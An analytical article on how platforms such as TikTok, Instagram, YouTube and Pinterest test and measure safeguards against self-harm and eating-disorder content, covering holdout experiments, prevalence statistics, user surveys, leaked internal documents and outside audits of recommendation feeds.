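Leaving ten times as many people without the safeguard makes the test only about three times as precise. TikTok's 10% group left 13.5 million more people unprotected than a 1% group would have, so that the company could detect a loss of 56,000 daily users instead of 170,000. These figures are for a single day. TikTok could have made a test with a smaller group more precise by averaging over many days and adjusting for users' earlier habits.

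It's hard to see a good use for the extra precision. If TikTok meant to keep the safeguard anyway, a more exact figure would mainly have helped it forecast its business. If it would have withdrawn the safeguard over a loss of 0.1 percentage points, users' protection depended on a very small change in engagement. Pixel Envy asks whether TikTok would have considered a rollback if the metrics had fallen, and the senators ask whether the company has ever dropped or changed a safety feature for that reason.

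Testing whether the safeguard changes what people see takes far fewer users. Suppose distressing videos dominate the feeds of 2% of users without the safeguard and 1% of users with it. A control group of about 1,500 people would be enough to detect that difference, and about 15 of them would have a distressing feed that the safeguard would have prevented. A control group of 1% of all users would include 15,000 such people, and a group of 10% would include 150,000. On these invented figures, the more exact estimate of daily use did not justify exposing so many more people to distressing feeds.

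Rare outcomes are a better reason for a large control group. If one user in 1,000 looks for crisis help in a given month, and the safeguard reduces that rate by 5%, a test needs about three million people in the control group to detect the change. Knowing whether a safeguard prevents crises would be very valuable, but the published extracts from TikTok's review mention only daily active users and unspecified "core metrics", not an outcome of this kind.

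### Why test a safeguard at all

Without an experiment, a company can easily mistake the effect of some other change for the effect of its safeguard. Feeds change all the time as engineers retrain models, creators follow new trends and users react to the news. If distressing videos become less common in the month after a safeguard launches, one of these other changes may be the cause.

A safeguard can also do harm, for example by removing mostly supportive videos because they are easiest to recognise, or by prompting users to search for what the feed no longer shows them. Without a control group, a company could keep a useless safeguard for years and tell parents and regulators that it protects users.

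Medical researchers accept control groups when they are unsure whether a treatment helps, and they stop a trial early if the answer becomes clear. TikTok may have been less unsure about its change. Pixel Envy contrasts TikTok's 90/10 split with Google's practice of trying new features on a small group first, and suggests that TikTok already had a hunch the change was an improvement.

The split still gives more users the safeguard at first than a launch that starts with 1% of them. According to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users*, the holdout lasted up to a year. A 10% holdout lasting a few weeks would have been easier to defend, but including children is hard to justify for any length of time.

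New York's lawsuit alleges that TikTok repeatedly ran placebo tests in 2023 on "Algo Refresh", its tool for resetting a feed. Such tests raise a further problem because the users in them had asked for protection. Novak Jones reports that TikTok allegedly compared how long users stayed and how advertising revenue changed. A placebo can separate the effect of a reset from the effect of pressing a button and expecting the feed to improve, but participants in a medical trial normally know that they may receive one. The lawsuit quotes a TikTok product manager who objected that the feature was about transparency and control and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that".

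### Safer designs

A former trust and safety team leader who worked at TikTok when the backtest began told Businessweek he hadn't known about it. He said such tests are common in the industry, but that this control group was much too large and the experiment should have excluded minors and dangerous content such as suicide videos.

If a platform tests a safeguard only on adults, it may not learn how well the safeguard works for teenagers. But it can test different versions on teenagers without leaving any of them unprotected. For example, it could compare a limit of two distressing videos in every ten with a limit of one in ten. It could also introduce a new safeguard to everyone in random order over four weeks, and compare users who already have it with those who don't yet.

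Shorter tests reduce exposure too. A 10% holdout that lasts a year adds up to about 5.5 billion user-days without the safeguard, while a 1% holdout that lasts a week adds up to 10.5 million. But if the platform picks a new 1% of users every week, the yearly total is still a tenth of that for the 10% holdout, and up to half of all users spend a week without the safeguard.

The seven-day limit in TikTok's review would have removed Nasca's account from the control group on 1 February 2022. A feed can still fill with distressing videos within a week, and a week is too short to reveal effects that build up over months.

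A stopping rule ends a test when the evidence is strong enough. Before the test starts, the team decides how large a difference in exposure between the groups would lead it to turn the safeguard on for everyone. The statistical standard has to be stricter than usual because each check of the results adds another chance of a false alarm. Checking five times at the usual 5% significance level raises that chance to about 14%.

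A platform can also stop the experiment for one person. If more than half of someone's last 50 videos were distressing, the software could turn the safeguard on for that account. Researchers would still count the user in the original group and record the change. Nasca's feed averaged above that level for two weeks, so such a rule would probably have taken effect if the classifier had recognised the videos.

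### Safety metrics in the launch decision

Changes to a feed can affect safety even though most of them aren't safeguards. A new ranking model might raise watch time partly by showing more distressing videos to people who linger on them. A company that looks only at engagement would treat that increase as a reason to launch the model.

To prevent this, a company can give a safety metric the power to block a launch:

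> launch only if the upper bound on the increase in harmful exposure ≤ δ

Here δ is the largest increase the company will accept, and the upper bound is the top of the 95% confidence interval, the range of increases that fit the data reasonably well. This rule is stricter than checking whether the increase is statistically significant. Suppose distressing videos dominate 1% of feeds, and the estimated increase from a new model is 0.1 percentage points, with an interval from −0.1 to +0.3. The increase isn't significant, but the model may have made such feeds 30% more common. If δ is 0.05 percentage points, the company would have to improve the model or run a larger test before launch.

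A measure in Ofcom's code of practice on illegal content applies to services that test recommender changes on live users and are at medium or high risk of at least two listed kinds of illegal content. These services should collect safety metrics that help them judge whether a change would increase users' exposure to illegal content. The measure doesn't set a level at which they must abandon the change. It also wouldn't cover most of the videos in Nasca's feed, which were sad but probably legal.

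None of the three recommender measures in Ofcom's children's code deals specifically with testing. But measure E1 calls for providers to keep suspected self-harm content out of every protected user's feed, with no exception for experiments. A provider that switched off this filter for a control group of British children would therefore depart from the measure.

Managers decide whether a poor result on a safety metric blocks a launch. In March 2026 the BBC published accounts from more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders, in the documentary *Inside the Rage Machine* and a report by Marianna Spring and Mike Radford. In an extract quoted in OSnews' *Meta and TikTok let harmful content rise after evidence outrage drove engagement*, a Meta engineer says senior management told them to allow more "borderline" harmful content in feeds to compete with TikTok. The engineer recalled managers saying,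 more or less, that this was because Meta's shares had fallen.

A TikTok employee showed the BBC internal dashboards of user complaints. In the report, as republished by MyJoyOnline, the employee said staff had to put several cases involving politicians ahead of reports about harmful posts featuring children. The aim was to keep good relations with political figures and avoid regulation or bans. According to Ground News' *TikTok and Meta risked safety to win algorithm arms race, whistleblowers say*, the BBC also reported that Meta assigned 700 staff to Instagram Reels while refusing to hire specialists for its safety teams.

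The whistleblowers' statements are weaker evidence about self-harm content than TikTok's review of Nasca's account. The engineer's examples of borderline content were misogyny and conspiracy theories, and the TikTok employee described how staff handled complaints, not how the feed chose videos. Meta denied that it deliberately amplifies harmful content for financial gain, and TikTok rejected the whistleblowers' claims.

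## How platforms measure what gets through

Meta says it finds 99% of the suicide and self-injury content it removes before anyone reports it. This percentage is called the proactive rate. The company, then named Facebook, acknowledged that "our proactive rate doesn't tell us what we are missing" (Facebook, 2021). It preferred prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content, which it had argued also captures harmful posts that nobody detects or reports (Facebook, 2019).

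### Sampling and labelling views

The calculation is a simple division:

> prevalence = views of rule-breaking content / all views

Platforms can't label every view, so they label a sample. According to Meta's guide *Prevalence*, the company counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen. Reviewers decide which posts in a sample of views break the rules. Two people may review the same post, and a third settles any disagreement. If five of 10,000 sampled views were of rule-breaking posts, the estimated prevalence is 0.05%.

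Meta publishes the result as a range with 95% confidence. When the sample contains too few examples of a rare violation, Meta publishes only an upper limit.

To estimate a rate as small as 0.05% to within a tenth of its value, a platform would have to label about 770,000 randomly chosen views. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest can label fewer. Its system is more likely to sample posts that have many views or a high risk score, and it corrects for this when calculating the rate. If one post was ten times as likely as another to be sampled, each of its views counts a tenth as much. Using risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy.

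Relying too heavily on the risk score to choose which posts to sample makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, sampling by the fourth power of the score made the range of uncertainty almost three times as wide as sampling by the plain score. Low-scoring posts then rarely enter the sample, and each one that does has a very large effect on the estimate. These posts matter a great deal for self-harm content, because filters tend to let through coded posts with low risk scores. Pinterest's formula therefore gives every post some chance of selection.

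### Errors in the labels

A language model labels Pinterest's samples, and people check some of its decisions. Even a very accurate labeller can distort a small rate. If *p* is the true prevalence, *r* the labeller's recall and *f* the share of harmless views it wrongly labels as violations, then

> measured prevalence = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose 500 of a million views are harmful. A labeller with 90% recall finds 450 of them. If it also mislabels one harmless view in 1,000, it adds about 1,000 false violations, and the measured rate is 0.145% instead of 0.05%. A platform that knows *r* and *f* can correct for this:

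> *p* = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Pinterest makes this correction only when there are enough false violations to matter. Dobi and colleagues say these posts are rarely harmless and usually come close to breaking a rule.

Changes in labelling can also be mistaken for changes in the feed. In late 2025, the published rate for nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better training for reviewers and changes in how they work. In March 2026, it said its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence, which could shift the rates again.

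Reviewers can also mistake a harmful post for a harmless one. If a post uses a coded phrase that neither the filter nor the reviewer recognizes, it gets through and is counted as harmless in the published rate.

### What the published figures count

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) covers the first half of the year and has a category for suicide, self-injury and eating disorders. Meta counts content that encourages any of the three or attacks victims and survivors, but not posts in which people discuss these subjects or seek support. It charts the category's prevalence separately. Meta says prevalence was consistent across most areas, and the report's written summary gives new rates only for the two exceptions, nudity and graphic violence.

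The report measures violations of Meta's Community Standards, not of its stricter Recommendation Guidelines. If Reels recommended posts that merely discuss self-harm to a teenager, Meta would be breaking its own rule for recommendations, but those posts would not count toward the published rate.

The rate also averages over users of all ages. In March 2026, Tomas Kabbabe, Instagram's director of data science, gave a figure for teenagers when he testified in New Mexico's case against Meta. He told the jury that content banned under Meta's rules makes up 0.35% of what teenagers see on Instagram (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta says harmful content rare on Instagram*). That figure covers every kind of banned content, including sexual exploitation, so the share for self-harm content must be smaller.

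YouTube publishes a "violative view rate", which Google's *Transparency Report* defines as the estimated share of views that go to videos breaking any of YouTube's rules except those on spam. Because it covers so many rules, the rate doesn't show how common self-harm videos are. It was 0.16% to 0.18% when YouTube (2021) first published it, more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017. Rule changes can also affect the rate, and stricter rules on gambling raised it slightly in early 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. YouTube didn't publish data on flags for suicide, self-harm and eating disorders until its report for July to September 2025, and flags don't measure views.

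The headline measures that Kieran Maynard lists from TikTok's enforcement report are the number of removals, how many TikTok made before any user report, how fast it made them and how many videos it restored. The list has no prevalence figure. TikTok removed about 0.5% of uploads in early 2026, but this can't be compared with Instagram's 0.35% of views, because a removed video counts once however many people watched it.

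Pinterest has measured prevalence daily for over a year, but keeps the levels for sensitive policies confidential.

### What a rate of 0.05% means for users

Suppose 0.05% of views go to harmful videos and each user sees 200 videos a day, or 6,000 in 30 days. The average user then sees three harmful videos a month. If every view carries the same risk, the chance of seeing at least one is

> 1 − 0.9995⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

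But recommendation feeds don't spread distressing content evenly. The same average could come from 1% of users whose feeds are 5% harmful, while everyone else sees none. Each person in that 1% would see 300 harmful videos a month.

| | Even exposure | Concentrated exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Average harmful videos per user in 30 days | 3 | 3 |
| Users who see at least one | 95% | 1% |
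| Users who see 100 or more | Almost none | 1% |

Prevalence counts one person seeing 300 self-harm videos the same as 300 people seeing one each. Meta's guide states the underlying assumption, that harm is proportional to the number of views. That assumption is hard to defend for a child who is already unwell.

At the 0.35% rate Kabbabe gave for all banned content, a teenager who saw 200 posts a day would see an average of 21 banned posts a month. One person's exposure can be far above such averages. In Chase Nasca's TikTok feed, almost one video in ten broke the rules.

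### What a clean sample proves

If reviewers find no violations in a sample, the true rate may still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent views contain no violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample:

> 95% upper bound ≈ 3/*n*

A sample of 1,000 views with no violations shows only that the violation rate is probably below 0.3%. To show that it is probably below 0.01%, a platform needs a sample of 30,000 views with no violations, assuming reviewers would recognise any that appeared.

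The sample also has to come from the group being measured. If teenagers account for 5% of views, a random sample of 30,000 views includes about 1,500 of theirs. If none of those is a violation, the upper bound on their violation rate is 0.2%, 20 times the bound for all users. The sample may contain hardly any views from teenagers who have lingered on self-harm content.

The formula also fails if too many views come from the same people. A researcher could collect 30,000 views by recording the 200 videos that each of 150 users watches in one day. In the concentrated example, the chance that all 150 users have clean feeds is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%. If they do, the researcher would conclude that the rate was below 0.01% when it was 0.05%.

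### Asking users what they saw

In June and July 2021, Meta surveyed almost 240,000 Instagram users about 22 kinds of harmful experience. Arturo Béjar, who later became a whistleblower, ran the survey, and its results became public through litigation. The campaign group CCDH obtained a copy, and its report *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* states that 6.7% of users reported seeing self-harm content in the previous seven days, three to four times on average.

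Rozen (2026) reports in *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* that about 8% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had "seen someone harm themselves or threaten to do so on Instagram". This figure is probably from the same survey.

These percentages look much larger than any published prevalence, partly because they count people instead of views. If 6.7% of users see self-harm content 3.5 times a week, the average across all users is 0.23 times a week. If users see an average of 1,400 posts a week, that is about 0.017% of views. A company could truthfully report a prevalence below 0.02% while one user in 15 saw self-harm content every week.

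The survey also suggests that exposure is concentrated. If those encounters were spread at random, about 21% of users would have had at least one, and most of them only one. Fewer users than that reported any, and those who did reported several. Some users who reported none may have forgotten or not noticed a single post, which would produce a similar pattern.

Surveys that cover different periods aren't comparable either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center describes a 2018 survey of 729 US adults aged 18 to 29, in which 43% had seen a self-harm post on Instagram at least once. This is far above 6.7%, but the figure covers the respondents' entire time on the app, and more than 80% of them were women.

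Users and reviewers also judge by different standards. A user who reads a stranger's threat of self-harm may report a bad experience, while a reviewer may classify the same post as a permitted plea for help. Surveys can cover private messages, which Meta's prevalence measure leaves out, and record how people reacted. Of respondents who saw self-harm content, 41.9% said they had closed the app afterwards.

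In a deposition, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". People can misremember, and those who choose to answer may differ from those who don't, so the 6.7% is only approximate. But prevalence isn't an adequate replacement for surveys, because it doesn't count posts that the rules permit. Béjar told Congress there was a "material gap" between Meta's narrow definition of prevalence and the distressing experiences people have on its apps.

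User reports don't reliably show how much harmful content gets through. Dobi and colleagues found that the prevalence of such content on Pinterest was only weakly related to the number of confirmed reports, and noted that people who look for harmful content don't always report it.

### TikTok's internal documents

In October 2024, state attorneys general sued TikTok after investigating it for more than two years. Kentucky's complaint had faulty redactions, and Kentucky Public Radio recovered about 30 pages of hidden text by copying and pasting it. After the station published extracts, a judge sealed the complaint. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) describes the contents, which mostly summarise internal studies and messages.

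According to the documents, software usually checked videos first, and videos went through later rounds of human review only if they reached a certain number of views. These later rounds often failed to consider some kinds of content or age-specific rules. TikTok's studies found that some suicide and self-harm content had passed the early rounds of human moderation. Some self-harm videos got more than 75,000 views before TikTok identified and removed them.

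TikTok also calculated "leakage" rates, the share of rule-breaking content that it failed to remove. The six published rates range from about 30% to 100%, but all concern the abuse or sexual exploitation of minors, not self-harm. They may also come from small samples. For example, missing 9 of 23 items would give the published rate of 39.13% for physical abuse.

Staff also tested the feed themselves. One employee followed several accounts that posted sad content and wrote that it took 20 minutes to fall into a "negative" filter bubble. Another document said that TikTok could have more moderators label content, but that this "requires large human efforts".

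The documents give more detail on TikTok's tools for limiting screen time. A prompt after 60 minutes reduced teenagers' average daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107. TikTok measured the tool's success by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". An executive said that videos telling users to take a break made a good talking point with policymakers but were "not altogether effective". Even if exposure to harmful content fell in proportion to time spent, the 60-minute prompt would have reduced it by 1.4%.

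TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He cited the removal of suspected underage users, default screen-time limits, parental controls and private accounts for under-16s. Lawyers building a case chose the extracts, so they may not be typical. But Haurek's examples don't address the finding about self-harm videos, and one of them is the kind of time limit that had little effect in TikTok's own test.

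Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked TikTok for all documents related to the disclosures, *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reported two days later. TikTok's review of Nasca's account, which became public in 2026, gives the rate of rule-breaking videos in one person's feed, which the earlier documents did not include. TikTok reconstructed that feed a year after his death, so it can measure exposure for individual users.

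Litigation has also produced evidence about safety tools. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found in internal company data that often fewer than 2% of minors used screen-time limits and break reminders. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't turn on its optional reminders. Far more users keep a setting that is on by default. According to PPC Land (2026), Meta says nine in ten teenagers have stayed in its default content setting for ages 13 and over. That figure doesn't measure how much harmful content they see with the setting on.

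### Measures that would test the rule

To test a rule about recommendations, reviewers would have to label whether the feed may recommend the video in each sampled view, as well as whether the video may stay on the platform. They could also label permitted videos on distressing themes, so that the company could count how often the feed shows many of them in a row.

The sample should cover every user the rule protects. If a platform samples only the accounts it recognises as teenagers', it misses minors whose accounts show a false age, and they may get no filter at all. In the earlier example, where a platform mistook a fifth of minors for adults, such a sample would have missed five-sixths of the remaining harmful views. In the UK, measure E1 protects everyone who hasn't passed an age check, so a platform could sample from all of those users' accounts.

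The platform could then estimate how many harmful recommendations each protected user receives in a month. Dobi and colleagues propose a related measure, "user reach", which is the share of daily users who see at least one violation. Estimating it requires sampling users and then sampling each user's views, and they leave the details to future work. Reach alone would be misleading, because it is 95% in the even example and only 1% in the concentrated one, although the second is probably more dangerous. A platform would also have to report the upper tail of the distribution, such as the share of protected users who saw 100 or more harmful videos.

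Such a measurement is feasible. Suppose a platform samples 10,000 minors and labels 100 views from each. That is one million views, fewer than Pinterest's system labels in a day. If 1% of the minors, or 100, have feeds that are 5% harmful, about 88 of them will have at least three harmful videos in their samples. If the labeller wrongly flags one harmless video in 1,000 at random, only one or two of the other 9,900 minors will have three or more videos flagged. False labels distort this measure much less than they distort prevalence, though they would distort it more if they clustered in the feeds of people who watch recovery diaries. The platform would also be handling sensitive records, and should delete the link to each account once it has counted the views.

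Time to label is most useful when measured by how many views a video gets before it is labeled. For removed videos, YouTube publishes how many had no views, 1 to 10 views, and so on up to more than 10,000. This is more informative than the share removed within 24 hours, but the top band groups a video with 75,000 views with one that has ten million. The figures also omit videos that are allowed to stay up but shouldn't appear in certain feeds. For those, a platform could report how many protected users saw each video before the label took effect.

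Finally, each part of an app needs its own measurement. Meta's prevalence measure covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that produce more than 90% of views, so it can omit a small feature with a high rate. Even when the measure includes such a feature, the overall rate can be low. For example, if the main feed has 95% of views and a rate of 0.02%, and search has the other 5% and a rate of 0.62%, the overall rate is 0.05%. Pinterest can calculate a rate for each part of its app without drawing another sample, because its system stores where each sampled post received its views.

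## How outside researchers test the feeds

Most outside researchers create test accounts, make the accounts appear interested in a subject, and count what the feed then recommends. They use this method because they can't draw a random sample of what users see, since only the companies hold those records.

### From a new account to a coded video

Researchers open an account with a chosen age and location. They also have to stop the app from recognising the phone. For Amnesty International's *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a study of TikTok in France, researchers cleared the app's data, uninstalled it and changed the phone's advertising ID between automated accounts.

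Next they seed each account, which means using it in ways that signal an interest. They can search for a subject, like posts, follow people or watch some videos for longer than others. They then scroll through the feed and capture each recommendation with software or a screen recording. Finally, people or a classifier sort the videos into categories, a step called coding.

A researcher running a test account by hand can recognise a despairing video from its music or on-screen text, but can manage only a few accounts. Software can run dozens of accounts identically, but often has to recognise videos by their hashtags and captions. Real users can also donate their viewing histories, which EU data protection law lets them request from a platform. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* notes that donated data reflects natural behaviour but doesn't let researchers vary one condition at a time.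 People who volunteer their data may differ from those who don't, and someone in crisis may be especially unlikely to volunteer.

### The Molly Rose Foundation's test

The Molly Rose Foundation tested Instagram Reels and TikTok using accounts registered to a 15-year-old girl. From November 2024 to March 2025, its researchers heavily seeded the accounts by viewing popular posts under hashtags associated with suicide, self-harm and depression. In May and June 2025, they watched 300 Reels and 342 TikTok videos, one after another, as the apps recommended them, and judged 97% of the Reels and 96% of the TikTok videos harmful.

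The foundation counted a video as harmful if it promoted or glorified suicide or self-harm, referred to suicide methods, or referred to suicidal or self-harming thoughts. It also counted videos with intense themes of hopelessness, misery and despair if they posed a greater risk when watched in large numbers. Most of the Reels qualified because of this cumulative risk. A video could fall into more than one category, as some Reels did.

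| Content of recommended Reels | 2023 (100 videos) | 2025 (300 videos) |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes or glorifies suicide or self-harm | 13% | 8% |
| Refers to suicide methods | 14% | 20% |
| Refers to suicidal or self-harming thoughts | 55% | 44% |
| Intense depression, misery and despair | 99% | 97% |
| Any of these | 99% | 97% |

The foundation credits Instagram's Teen Accounts with the shift away from the first and third categories. But the 2023 sample was so small that chance could explain each of these changes, and the test had no comparison group without Teen Accounts.

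On TikTok, 8% of the harmful videos promoted or glorified suicide or self-harm, 16% referred to methods, and 55% referred to suicidal or self-harming thoughts or behaviour. The foundation concludes that TikTok has become riskier since 2023, based mainly on popular posts under the chosen hashtags, where the harmful share rose from 49% to 66%. This rise doesn't show whether the For You feed got worse.

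Some details are more informative about TikTok's safeguards than the 96% figure. The harmful videos averaged more than 303,000 likes, and 9% had at least a million, so TikTok's extra review of popular videos should have given moderators another chance to catch them. One video carried a warning label, which suggests TikTok had identified a risk and recommended the video anyway. Posts offering peer support or advice appeared regularly under the hashtags but only once in the For You feed.

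Both apps had also added a feedback prompt, apparently to comply with measure E3 of the UK code, under which children can give negative feedback. Even on videos about suicide, the prompt also included an option to ask for more of the same, with a message that similar videos would be shown for the next 30 days. The researchers used this option on harmful videos. If they did so while collecting the 642 videos, they strengthened the seed further.

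TikTok told Euronews that the findings "don't reflect the real experience of people on our platform", and that the foundation admits this in its report. *TikTok and Instagram accused of pushing suicide-related content to teens* (Galvin) also quotes Meta's objection to the method. The foundation does say that it didn't try to represent a typical child or imitate how teenagers use the apps. It also finished testing before the UK code took effect in July 2025, so its results can't show whether the code works.

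### Amnesty's tests of TikTok

Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) used a weaker seed than the foundation did but, unlike the foundation, had comparison groups. Amnesty and its technical partners set up 40 automated accounts for invented 13-year-olds, half in the United States and half in Kenya. TikTok disabled nine of the Kenyan accounts before the test ended. Each account ran for about an hour a day for ten days and watched a video twice if its description contained a term from a prepared list. The accounts never liked, searched or followed, because doing so could have helped spread harmful posts to real users.

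Two groups rewatched only mental health videos. At the peak, between the fifth and eighth days, 40% to 55% of the videos in these groups' US feeds had a mental health term in the description. Another group rewatched both mental health videos and general ones, on subjects such as animals and comedy. In its US feeds, fewer than 1% of videos had a mental health term.

Amnesty says the likely explanation is that the general list had three times as many terms and that TikTok has far more videos on those subjects. A teenager with several interests may therefore get a much more varied feed than an account that rewatches only sad videos. But other interests don't guarantee a varied feed, as Chase Nasca's searches for sports and comedy show.

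Three reviewers independently coded 540 of the videos that TikTok had recommended to accounts in the first two groups. The share coded as potentially harmful rose from 17% on the first day to 44% on the tenth. Potentially harmful videos made up 62% of those with a listed term and 18% of those without one. Since only 21% of the sample had a listed term, just over half of the potentially harmful videos had none. Unless the software recognised these videos some other way, it would have skipped them, signalling to TikTok that the account wasn't interested.

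This may explain why feeds narrowed faster when a person ran the account. In the manual US test, the account got through its first 20 videos in under three minutes, and 57% of the videos after that concerned mental health. The Kenyan account took 20 minutes to reach a similar stage, after which 72% of its videos concerned mental health. Amnesty ran only one such account in each country, so these differences may have nothing to do with the countries.

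In July and August 2025, Amnesty ran three accounts by hand in France, again posing as 13-year-olds. All three received sad videos within five minutes, before they showed any preference. After the researchers rewatched such videos for 15 to 20 minutes, the feeds were almost entirely about mental health. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and the third did within three hours.

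The researchers then copied part of one account's history to new accounts. Software played the same videos for the same lengths of time, waited 30 minutes and collected 201 recommendations without reacting to any of them. The software did this for five lengths of history, with two accounts for each. When 4.9% of the history consisted of sad videos that the original account had rewatched, almost 13% of the recommendations were sad. When the share of those videos rose to 7.6%, 16% of the recommendations were sad.

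Amnesty describes this as more than doubling the share. The ratio is hard to interpret, because a feed in which 13% of everyone's videos were sad would produce the same result for the first history. The rise from one history to the next is better evidence that the feed was responding to what the accounts watched. The response was weaker for videos on self-harm and suicidal thoughts. A filter may have removed some of them, or TikTok may have had fewer to recommend.

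Amnesty says TikTok didn't comment on the findings before publication. The company later objected that the method predetermines the outcome, according to Particle News' *Amnesty France files DSA complaint accusing TikTok of steering teens into self-harm*.

### Eating disorder videos on YouTube

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, measures what YouTube suggests after a single video. In its 2024 test, a simulated 13-year-old girl in the United States watched a video about eating disorders, and the researchers recorded the top ten suggestions in the "Up Next" panel. They did this 100 times, clearing the history and cookies each time, as The Independent reports. This prevents one run from influencing the next, but it also means the test can't show whether a feed narrows over time.

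CBS News reported that 638 of the 1,000 suggestions concerned eating disorders or problematic weight loss, 344 were harmful by CCDH's definition, and 50 involved self-harm or suicide. CCDH counted a video as harmful if it promoted or glamorised eating disorders, contained weight-based bullying or showed behaviour that viewers could imitate. This definition is close to YouTube's own policy, so the results are easier to compare with a stated rule than the foundation's 96% and 97% are.

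A smaller test for the European Union produced a similar result, with 33 harmful videos among 100 suggestions. The researchers also used an EU account to report 28 videos to YouTube, which didn't remove, age-restrict or label 22 of them, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2025). YouTube may have disagreed about some of those videos, or its reporting system may have failed.

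In July 2026 CCDH published results for simulated 13-year-old girls in the US, the UK and the EU. The harmful share of YouTube's suggestions had fallen from one in three in 2024 to one in nine (MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026)). Citinewsroom's *YouTube still recommending eating disorder videos to teens, research finds* (2026) gives the new figure as one in ten. Chance would be unlikely to explain such a large fall even if the new test had covered only 100 suggestions.

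The cause is less certain. CCDH said that regulation and YouTube's own measures may be improving safety (Howse, *YouTube calls safety ‘top priority’ after study into child eating-disorder content*, 2026). But Tubefilter's *YouTube has limited eating disorder videos, but there’s more work to do* (2026) points out that YouTube was already acting against such videos at the time of the first study. The US results could help identify the cause, because neither the EU's Digital Services Act nor the UK's Online Safety Act applies there. A much smaller fall in the US would suggest that the laws had an effect. An equal fall would be harder to interpret, since YouTube could have responded to European law by changing its system worldwide.

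Protection varied between regions, according to the OECD's *YouTube's AI Algorithm Continues to Recommend Harmful Eating Disorder Content to Teens* (2026), though that source is an AI-generated summary. CCDH also found that panels offering crisis resources didn't consistently appear where users most needed them. A panel may help someone who sees it, but it doesn't remove the harmful video from the recommendations.

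In CCDH's better-known test of TikTok, from 2022, an account for a 13-year-old girl received suicide content within 2.6 minutes, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU initiative. New accounts with a username about losing weight were more likely than others to receive harmful recommendations. TikTok has since changed its rules and feed, so these results no longer describe what a new user would see.

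### Does seeding make the result trivial?

TikTok's objection that the outcome is predetermined is partly valid, because a feed that recommends cooking videos to people who watch them will tend to do the same with sad videos. A seeded account measures the share of harmful videos after someone has shown an interest, but not how many teenagers show that interest. If one teenager in 1,000 had a feed like that of the foundation's Instagram account and the others saw no harmful videos, such videos would make up only about 0.1% of what teenagers see.

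A rule against recommending self-harm content is supposed to hold whatever a user has watched, so seeding an account with related videos tests the rule where it matters most. An account used only to watch football would probably receive few self-harm videos even without a filter, because its viewing history would give the ranking system little basis for selecting them.

How many of the videos in the foundation's 97% count against a platform depends on which rule is applied. About 24 of the 300 Reels promoted or glorified suicide or self-harm, as did about 26 of the TikTok videos. If the foundation coded them correctly, they show that neither platform kept such material out of a child's feed. The despairing videos don't meet the UK's definition of primary priority content, so they aren't evidence of the same failure, but many appear to fall under Meta's and TikTok's stricter standards for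 recommendations.

Seeding is also the right way to test limits on repetition, because these limits rarely affect users who aren't drawn to the videos they cover. In its 2024 risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, TikTok said it aimed to prevent concentrated content on themes including sadness, loneliness and hopelessness. Amnesty used three French accounts that showed an interest in such videos, and found no sign that TikTok was breaking up runs of them.

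### Definitions, samples and coders

The same videos can produce very different headline figures depending on how strictly harm is defined. The table regroups Amnesty's 540 coded videos from 2023 under stricter and looser definitions.

| Videos counted as harmful | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All of Amnesty's categories | 147 | 27% |
| The same, without people describing their own experience and not romanticising it | 79 | 15% |
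| Only videos that glamorise or trivialise distress or self-harm, or that contain plans, methods or encouragement | 20 | 4% |
| Only videos that contain plans, methods or encouragement | 5 | 1% |

Amnesty used the broad definition because it was studying the cumulative effect of a feed, and the definition is reasonable for that purpose. It also published every category, so readers can apply their own definition. But almost half of the 147 videos were personal accounts of depression, and recommending those isn't a failure of a self-harm filter.

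Campaigners did the coding in several of these tests, and they have a stake in the result. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *YouTube’s Anorexia Algorithm* (2024) calls its findings a "clear, unchallengeable case for immediate change". Even an honest coder with a strong view may classify borderline videos as harmful more often than a neutral coder would. Amnesty reduced this risk in 2023 by using three reviewers and a majority vote. In 2025 it left a video out of the sad category if the reviewers disagreed. The foundation's account of its method doesn't mention a second coder.

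Platforms also have a stake in the results, and their reviewers can err by judging harmful posts to be safe, as the disagreement over Instagram posts at the Molly Russell inquest suggests.

The number of accounts limits these tests more than the number of videos does. Several hundred videos from one feed can show precisely what that feed contained, but little about how other feeds would respond to the same behaviour. In Amnesty's 2023 test, five US accounts had the same instructions. Mental health videos passed 60% of a day's recommendations on four of them but stayed below 45% on the fifth. The share of these videos first peaked after 500 to 600 videos on some accounts and after 1,500 to 2,000 on others.

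### What failed to replicate

TikTok changes so quickly that even a careful test can soon be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* describes about nine person-months spent trying to repeat two earlier studies of how the app personalises its feed. One study's code was no longer available, and the other's was incomplete. In one earlier set-up, the bots watched a smaller share of the videos they were meant to like than of the others, which could have signalled the opposite of the intended preference.

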